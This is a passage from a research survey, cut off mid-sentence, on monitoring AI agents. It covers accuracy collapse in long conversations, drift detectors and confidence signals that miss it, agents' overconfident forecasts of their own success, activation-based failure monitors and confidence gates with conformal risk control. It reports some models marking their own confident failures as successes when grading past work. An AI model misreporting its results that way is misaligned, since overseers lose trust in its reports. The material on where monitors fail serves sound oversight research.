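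| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary than with the full history. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

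The summary shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies the correct facts. The study can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that the models' own errors caused the whole collapse. A summary written by the model itself would probably help less, since it could contain the same errors.

### Signals that missed the collapse

Şenol measured three signals that need no correct answers. Consistency is how often pairs of repeated answers agree, a close relative of self-consistency. Stability is how similar the full text of the repeated replies is. Coherence is high when a second model finds few contradictions between successive steps of the reasoning. These are GPT-4o-mini's averages with the full history:

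| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Consistency among the replies fell overall, but slowly and mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved. Difference of confidences estimates accuracy by subtracting the fall in confidence from the initial accuracy. Doing the same with the overall fall in consistency would give an estimate of 46% for the last 20 turns, when the true accuracy was 8%.

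In the shorter maths problems, none of the three signals predicted failure on the final question. Their correlations with failure were between −0.05 and 0.02, although consistency was available for only 29 of the 48 problems.

Şenol then fed the signals into five drift detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN. A detector counted as giving early warning only if it raised an alarm before a detector tracking true accuracy did, kept its false alarm rate near 5%, and did both across models. With the full history, accuracy started falling at the first turn, so the detectors had no stable period to use as a baseline.

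The detectors had a better chance in the conversations with summaries, because accuracy there fell only when the questions became harder. The initial detectors couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, so Şenol also tried a faster version of CUSUM. Using coherence, it detected a change in 5 of 18 conversations for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama-3 and 8 for Gemma 3. When both the coherence and accuracy alarms went off, the coherence alarm came first in 3 of 5 conversations for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama-3 and 1 of 7 for Gemma 3.

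Another problem with confidence is that it can rise simply because a conversation gets longer. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from a series of hints. After an exchange with no information ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."), Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose by 15 points on average. Self-consistency was steadier but also rose sometimes.

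Şenol's results come from small or older models and from tasks with exact answers. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data on consistency and stability. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, so stronger models might stay accurate for longer. Şenol also didn't test token entropy or semantic entropy.

### How small a drop can one conversation reveal?

Collecting more data doesn't help a monitor whose signal carries no information about accuracy. Even an informative signal can fail, because one conversation contains too few answers. Şenol calculates how much this shortage limits a monitor that has a label showing whether each answer is right.

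Suppose the monitor averages the last $W$ answers in each of $m$ conversations, which gives $n=mW$ results. Accuracy is $p_0$ at first and $p_1=p_0-\delta$ after a drop. If the results are independent, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. To keep the false-alarm rate at $\alpha$, the monitor must set its threshold at

$$k=p_0-\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0}{\sqrt n},$$

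where $z_q$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $q$ of the area below it. To detect the drop with probability $\beta$, this threshold must also be far enough above the new average:

$$k\ge p_1+\frac{z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives the smallest detectable drop:

$$\delta\ge\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

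Take an initial accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Then $\sigma_0=0.4$, $z_{0.95}=1.645$ and $z_{0.8}=0.842$. A drop of 24 points would leave accuracy at 56%, so $\sigma_1\approx0.50$. For one conversation, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{1.645\times0.40+0.842\times0.50}{\sqrt{20}}\approx0.24,$$

so 24 points is about the smallest drop the monitor can detect. Checking at every turn requires a stricter threshold, which raises the minimum. Şenol also simulated the actual detectors, requiring detection within 33 turns.

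| Conversations | One check | 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The harder questions in Şenol's conversations lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, which is usually too little to detect in one conversation. But the label-free signals also hardly fell, or moved the wrong way, when accuracy collapsed from 60% to 10%. The length of the conversation doesn't explain that failure, because by the same formula, a monitor given the correct answers and the normal accuracy of 60% could detect a drop of about 27 points.

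Pooling conversations makes smaller changes visible, but it doesn't make a poor signal informative. With enough conversations, a monitor could easily detect the rise in stability from 0.94 to 0.98, yet that rise would not show whether the answers had become better or worse. Pooling also shows only that conversations tend to decay after a certain number of turns, not which ones have gone wrong.

### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

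Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the average for a reply of $n$ tokens is

$$\bar H=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_v P_i(v)\ln P_i(v).$$

Unlike semantic entropy, this requires only one reply. ERGO compares each reply's average with the previous one. If the increase exceeds a threshold, it resets the conversation:

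1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues report that, on five of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.8 with ERGO, 44.3 without it, and 73.8 when it received everything at once. GPT-4o averaged 75.6, 51.4 and 79.2 in the same three conditions.

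The resets may not explain all of this gain. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces of an instruction, and a task had about six pieces, which suggests a reset in roughly one conversation in eight or nine. That seems too few to raise the average by 24 points, unless resets were much more common on some tasks. The scores without ERGO came from Laban and Hayashi's earlier experiment, so differences between the two experiments may also have contributed.

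A comparison of reset rules gives better evidence that entropy helps time resets. With Llama 3.1 8B on a task that required calling software functions, ERGO improved accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones, and it used fewer resets than either. This test had only 50 questions. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points while fixed-interval resets gained 26, but ERGO reset more than twice as often.

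The study didn't measure how often a jump in entropy coincided with a wrong answer, and its conversations were short. Entropy may also miss the warehouse error, since a model that treats its earlier total of 60 as correct can subtract 15 without becoming uncertain. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), signals computed from token statistics detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that the researchers inserted into 100-turn conversations. Those disturbances were abrupt, but accuracy in Şenol's conversations fell without any abrupt disturbance.

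### Asking again without the history

Şenol proposes asking the model the question again, either without the conversation history or with a verified record of the facts, and comparing the answers. If the model has been relying on an earlier mistake, the new answer may differ. Şenol hasn't tested this as an alarm, but the maths study gives an idea of how it might work. With the full conversation, the three models gave 67 wrong final answers. In 34 of those cases, the same model was right when it saw only the user's messages. Of the 77 right answers, 5 became wrong in the same test. A monitor that compared the two answers would have flagged at least 51% of the errors and about 6% of the correct answers.

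Li and colleagues' larger experiment gives a similar detection rate but more false alarms. They replayed finished conversations with each earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks scored as right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (51%) and turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Some of those changes were probably random, because repeating the same replay didn't always give the same result.

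Removing earlier replies raised scores by 22 points for calling software functions but lowered them by 13 for writing code, where those replies may contain useful work. Li and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B for signs that an earlier reply was affecting the outcome, but found none that worked across tasks.

The second query still needs enough information to answer the question. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 36% of later messages in real chats made sense on their own, and that deleting the whole history made answers much worse. Keeping the user's messages avoids most of this loss, but not when a user refers to something the model wrote, as in "the second one is not working".

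In a long conversation, even the user's messages may be too much for the model to track. Şenol's 100-turn study didn't test the models on those messages alone, so it's unknown whether a second query would have given the right answer.

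## Can an agent tell whether its own task will succeed?

Agents usually overestimate their chance of completing a task. Their estimates are most informative once the work is finished, when they can separate successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.85 on some kinds of task. In a study of difficult coding tasks, however, estimates made before or after the work were only slightly better than guessing.

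### Why many steps are harder to predict than one answer

A model rating its confidence in a single answer is judging something that already exists, but an agent forecasting whether a whole task will succeed must also account for steps it hasn't taken yet. An early mistake may also show up only much later, as when a bad edit at step 3 breaks a test at step 30.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Small errors in the agent's confidence about each step become large errors in its forecast for the whole task. An agent that states 97% per step when the true figure is 93% would forecast a 54% chance of success, when the true chance is 23%.

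Real steps rarely meet those two conditions. An agent that notices and repairs four in five of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 99% per step, which gives it an 82% chance of success over 20 steps. But an agent that misreads the request may carry out all 20 steps correctly and still fail.

The product of the step confidences also partly reflects how long the run was. If an agent is 95% confident at every step, the product after $T$ steps is $0.95^T$. Suppose its successful runs take 10 steps and its failed runs take 40. The products are then about 60% and 13%, which separate success from failure perfectly even though the agent was equally confident at every step of both.

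*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested for this effect by replacing the agent's confidences with random numbers. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5.1 on three sets of tasks: shopping in a simulated store, household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, and errands on copies of real websites. Each range covers three ways of prompting the agent.

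| Score for the whole run | Shopping | Household chores | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the step confidences | 0.78–0.88 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.71–0.81 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.74–0.84 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Confidence at the last step | 0.81–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.42–0.73 |

On household chores, random numbers did about as well as the real confidences, and counting steps did better than either. Failed runs there were simply longer. (Matsnev's formula takes the $T$-th root of the product, which would remove most of this effect, but the results fit the plain product. In one set-up, random numbers gave an ECE of 0.57 when 57.5% of runs succeeded, so nearly all the scores must have been close to zero.)

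The length of a run is a clue to failure, but a step counter is enough to measure it, and nobody knows the final length while the agent is still working. The confidence at the last step avoids the multiplication and often ranked runs well, but it was badly calibrated. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every case, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 across the three prompts and five sets of tasks.

### Forecasts before and after a coding task

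*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected three models' estimates of the chance of success at several points in the same coding tasks. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy made the estimates. The estimator could read files but couldn't run code, so it couldn't see test results.

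Before the work, the estimator saw the task description and the software project. Afterwards, a new estimator saw the task and the finished patch. In another version of this review, the estimator was told to look for bugs before giving a numerical estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
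| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. Even Claude's best Brier score, 0.26, was worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by answering "27%" every time. The gap was larger for the other two models.

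For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The first estimator gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer thought the finished patch's logic was sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

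These differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The study provides much stronger evidence that the agents are overconfident than it does about when to ask them for an estimate.

Models favoring their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

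Newer and stronger models may be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

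GLM-5.2's forecasts were still a weak guide to whether it would succeed at an individual task. Their Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, while forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, showing the estimator the agent's steps so far. The average estimates fell as the work went on.

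| | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

The estimates fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the fall was a poor warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). GPT's AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, and Claude's dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

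GPT's estimates were on average 32 points too high at the 25% mark and 12 points too high at the 75% mark, but even the later estimates hardly helped to identify which runs would fail.

Agents that rate their own unfinished work don't always become more doubtful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. Confidence fell in Kaddour's study, perhaps partly because the estimators were separate copies prompted to look for signs of confusion.

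On research tasks, a clear signal of whether the agent will succeed may not appear until the last step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on questions that mostly require long web searches, and had them state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of this stated confidence was 0.60 at the halfway point and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Token probabilities did no better at any point, and neither did classifiers that combined several signals.

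Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and found the right person only after combining the two. Its early confidence was therefore in a search it later abandoned. On the hardest set of English-language questions, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

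Changing direction is harder in coding because earlier steps leave files and settings behind. On command-line tasks, three of the models had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, so the near-chance results on SWE-bench Pro don't apply to all coding work. The working agent in these tests had run commands and seen their output, whereas Kaddour's reviewers could only read.

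The timing also affects what to do about low confidence. Li and colleagues compared an agent that stopped to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped with one that finished, then started again if its final confidence was low. Starting again gave higher accuracy on all three sets of questions and for both models, with a similar number of steps. The final confidence was still far too high, averaging 65% when about 31% of the runs succeeded.

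### What asking for bugs improves

Lowering every estimate by the same amount can improve an overconfident reviewer's calibration but not its AUROC. To improve AUROC, the reviewer has to lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, asking models to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so almost all of the change was a uniform shift. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from estimates to known outcomes, reduced GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs lowered it only to 0.30. But Platt scaling needs labels, and it can't improve how well the estimates rank successful patches above failed ones.

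For the other two models, the search for bugs may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). One of the failed patches was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

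Asking for bugs also made the models agree less. Before work on the tasks began, all three made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Do forecasts improve with experience?

Feedback can make an agent more cautious without helping it recognise which tasks it will fail. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half, and kept the earlier outcomes in its context.

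Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so the gain came from accepting fewer bad contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. After eight contracts, every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time.

A longer record helps more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, store an agent's past tasks with its stated confidence and the actual outcomes. Their method, XConf, estimates the chance that a new task has succeeded in four steps:

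1. The agent finishes the task, writes a short reflection and states its confidence.
2. XConf finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the agent had similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded.
3. The agent reads records of these tasks and states its confidence again.
4. XConf averages the share from step 2 and the new confidence from step 3.

For example, suppose an agent is 90% confident, but only 30 of the 50 similar tasks (60%) succeeded. If it lowers its confidence to 70% after reading the records, the final estimate is the average of 60% and 70%, or 65%.

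On AppWorld, a set of everyday-app tasks, XConf raised the average AUROC over four models from 0.72 to 0.86. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 to 0.83 for plain stated confidence, but one of the four models barely gained. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AppWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.63 with a record of 100 past tasks to 0.81 with the full record.

XConf still needs labels, because someone or something has to grade the past tasks. The grades can contain some errors. In one test, XConf kept most of its benefit when the grades came from a separate AI judge that was right 91% of the time. But when a model graded its own past work, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the model marked its confident failures as successes.

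Training can also teach an agent to predict whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each household task in ALFWorld six times and state its confidence at every step. The training rewarded confidence close to the final outcome, which was scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

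Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 20% of runs succeeded, and because failed runs were longer, only 6% of all steps came from successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The ranking improved less, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not how to tell when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a second text-based game, training improved the AUROC for same-task comparisons by 0.07 over the first three steps. A forecast based only on task difficulty could help decide which tasks to give to a person, but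 not which of several attempts at a task is best.

### Comparing a run with successful runs

A monitor can also look for failure without asking the agent to predict its own success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) builds a baseline from the model's internal activity during successful runs, then measures how far a new run departs from it. The paper tests this on agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run counts as successful if it leaves the right entries in the database. Many failed runs end without an error message, often with the agent politely transferring the customer to a human.

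Just before each action, the monitor records the network's activity as a list of $d$ numbers, $h_t$. From the successful runs it calculates the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. The distance of step $t$ from normal is

$$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert,$$

and the run's score is its largest $z_t$. Engineers can set the alarm threshold so that only 10% of the known successful runs exceed it. They need no examples of failure, but someone has to confirm that the reference runs succeeded.

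The main test used 660 runs by a small Llama model, only 64 of them successful.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activity from successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.43 |

The monitor's AUROC partly reflected transcript length, and it fell to 0.68 after Naagarajan and Streif removed that effect. On failures without tool errors, it was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). The language model judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so its verdicts were almost useless, and its underlying probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance.

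Most alarms would be false if the agent rarely failed. With the 10% threshold, 25% of alarms are correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct when 1% fail. These figures imply that the monitor catches about 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it would flag about 32 of the failures and 95 successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to choose which runs a person reviews first.

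The method requires the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet rarely provide. It also needs new successful runs for each kind of task and each agent. If a provider updates the model, the old runs no longer represent normal work, so engineers must recalibrate the monitor just when they want to know whether the update made the agent worse.

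## Can confidence decide when an agent may act alone?

A confidence gate lets an agent act alone when its confidence exceeds a threshold; otherwise, the decision goes to a person or a safe fallback. The gate can reduce the errors the agent makes when acting alone only if the agent's less confident actions are more often wrong. If accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, the agent will keep acting alone just as often, even though its actions have become less reliable.

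### The reject option

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule: decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining. For an agent, let $C_{\text{err}}$ be the cost of a wrong action, $C_{\text{def}}$ the cost of a deferral and $p$ the probability that the action is right. The agent should act when

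$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{err}}<C_{\text{def}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{C_{\text{def}}}{C_{\text{err}}}.$$

If a deferral is a fifth as bad as an error, the agent should act when $p$, its probability of being correct, is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is then the same whether $p$ is 88% or 96%.

We can measure a gate's performance by its coverage, the share of actions it lets through, and its selective risk, the error rate among those actions. If a gate lets through 60 of 100 actions and three of the 60 are wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%.

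An organisation that can't quantify the harm of an error can instead cap the selective risk and maximise coverage. If it has a fixed number of reviewers, it can set the coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss.

Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, but a model provides only an estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use labelled data to look for a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen limit, allowing for chance. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but the gate achieves high coverage only if errors tend to score lower than correct answers. On a collection of small photographs, the method guaranteed a selective risk of at most 1% with 99.9% probability.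 The classifier, which was wrong on about 6.5% of all images, still answered 79% of them. The guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the labelled ones.

### When a wrong action costs 20 deferrals

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, give a formula for the average cost per case at threshold $\tau$:

$$J(\tau)=C_{\text{err}}\cdot\text{Risk}(\tau)\cdot\text{Cov}(\tau)+C_{\text{def}}\cdot\bigl(1-\text{Cov}(\tau)\bigr).$$

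Suppose an agent decides refund requests for a shop. Deferring a request to staff costs \$1 of their time and a wrong decision costs \$20, so the agent should act alone only when its chance of error is below 5%. Of 1,000 requests, it is 99% confident on 400, 96% on 200, 90% on 200 and 70% on 200. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at first.

Then the shop changes its refund rules for some products, and the agent keeps applying the old ones. This raises the error rate by 8 percentage points at every confidence level, but the confidence scores stay the same.

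| The agent acts alone when confidence is | Coverage | Selective risk before | Cost before | Selective risk after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | \$1,000 | – | \$1,000 |
| 0.99 or more | 40% | 1% | \$680 | 9% | \$1,320 |
| 0.96 or more | 60% | 2% | \$640 | 10% | \$1,600 |
| 0.90 or more | 80% | 4% | \$840 | 12% | \$2,120 |
| Any level | 100% | 9.2% | \$1,840 | 17.2% | \$3,440 |

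Before the change, the best threshold is 0.96. Lowering it to 0.90 keeps the selective risk below 5%, at 4%, but the 200 extra requests have an error rate of 10%, so deferring them is better.

After the change, the gate still lets 600 requests through at 0.96, but 60 of the decisions are wrong instead of 12. Having staff decide every request would now be cheaper. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because even the most confident decisions are wrong 9% of the time. The shop can't see this in the gate's records, because average confidence and the number of deferrals haven't changed.

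A shift in the data can also make confidence worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares real gates with an ideal gate, which would defer every wrong answer before any right one. The real gates fell further behind as photographs were artificially corrupted more severely.

### A test on robots

Gaus and colleagues studied models that recognise human activities, which a robot might use to decide what to do. On EGO4D, a dataset of first-person video, the model had an error rate of 36.5%. The rate fell to 19.9% on its most confident 10% of predictions, but that is still far too high if one error is as bad as 20 deferrals. By the formula above, acting on only those predictions and deferring the rest would give an average loss equal to 1.30 deferrals per case, compared with 1 for deferring everything.

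The confidence threshold mattered much more than the choice of confidence measure. The researchers compared seven measures, including the spread of the model's probabilities and the combined predictions of three networks. When the thresholds gave the same coverage, the other six measures led to the same decision as a standard one in about 98% of cases or more. In a simulation of a robot steering through a narrow passage, letting the robot act alone more often raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%. The simulation was simple, and it matched activities to steering directions arbitrarily.

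Confidence remained useful under some kinds of damage to the data. When the researchers removed half the frames from EGO4D recordings, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.30, about the same as before. They also report that gating cut the error rate on these recordings from 38.8% to 11.5%, but this is hard to reconcile with their threshold, which was meant to let through 80% of undamaged cases. At that coverage, the error rate would be at least 23.5% even if every deferred case were wrong.

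Gating did little for a weak model that was 46% accurate on GTEA, a dataset with 20 activities. After frames were removed, its error rate was 56% with or without the gate. Gaus and colleagues also trained models on less data to find out how accurate a model must be before its confidence is a reliable guide to errors. The required accuracy was about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on a third dataset, so there is no universal minimum.

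The gate also failed to recognise new activities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish between rejecting ambiguous cases and rejecting cases unlike the training data. Confidence is better suited to the first. When Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the activities out of training, an unfamiliar activity received higher uncertainty than a familiar one 35%, 42% and 49% of the time on the three datasets. On EGO4D, the model's average confidence was 74% for activities it had never seen and 66% for familiar ones. Gaus and colleagues suggest that the model confidently mislabelled the new activities because they resembled familiar ones.

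### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or defers. The method uses a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases. It counts $W(\tau)$, the wrong actions that the gate would have let through at each threshold, and picks the lowest threshold for which

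$$\frac{W(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 allows for the next case being an error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. The proof doesn't require calibrated confidence or assume a particular kind of model.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled requests from before the rule change and wants the agent to make wrong decisions on at most 2% of all requests. A threshold of 0.90 lets through 32 errors, which gives $33/1001=3.3\%$. A threshold of 0.96 lets through 12, which gives 1.3%, so the method sets the threshold at 0.96.

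The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp that the outline missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so it must have been above 10% in many splits.

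The limit in this example also counts errors as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. A gate that acts on 10% of cases and gets 19.9% of those wrong, as on EGO4D, would satisfy a 2% limit because its errors make up only 1.99% of all cases. Selective risk, the error rate among the cases the agent acts on, is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it, for example when a few of the most confident actions are wrong. The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that this requirement matters because it keeps the method stable when one calibration case is added or removed.

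*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. It aims to keep the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out within a limit the user sets.

### When later cases differ from the calibration set

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but the refund requests aren't, because the rules changed after calibration. With the same threshold, the agent now makes wrong decisions on 6% of all requests, three times the limit. The steps within a single task generally aren't exchangeable either, since each depends on the ones before it.

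Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version for covariate shift that weights each calibration case in proportion to $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, as in importance weighting. This requires knowing or estimating the weights. The method wouldn't help the shop, because the requests haven't changed but the correct decisions have.

Adaptive gates become stricter after errors and looser after successes, so they need labels while the agent is working. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested one on language models that answer questions and extract information from text. When the data changed gradually, a gate with a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases, while the adaptive gate missed it in one.

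The adaptive version failed when Kotte calibrated it on one dataset and used it on another. The target was a selective risk of at most 10%, but the models' average error on the new datasets was 40% to 84%. Both the fixed and the adaptive thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs met the target in all 16, because it withheld any output it couldn't certify. Kotte proves that a method that receives labels only for the outputs it releases can't guarantee the target under arbitrary shift unless it releases nothing.

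Other methods also depend on a supply of labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) updates its gate and model using batches of labelled cases that arrive after the data change. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses models that keep learning while in use. It continuously tests the selective risk at each possible threshold, and was designed for models trained on tasks with verifiable answers.

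Even a perfect confidence signal can't make a weak agent safe at high coverage. If an agent is wrong on a share $\mu$ of cases and the selective risk must not exceed $\alpha$, Kotte shows that the gate must defer at least

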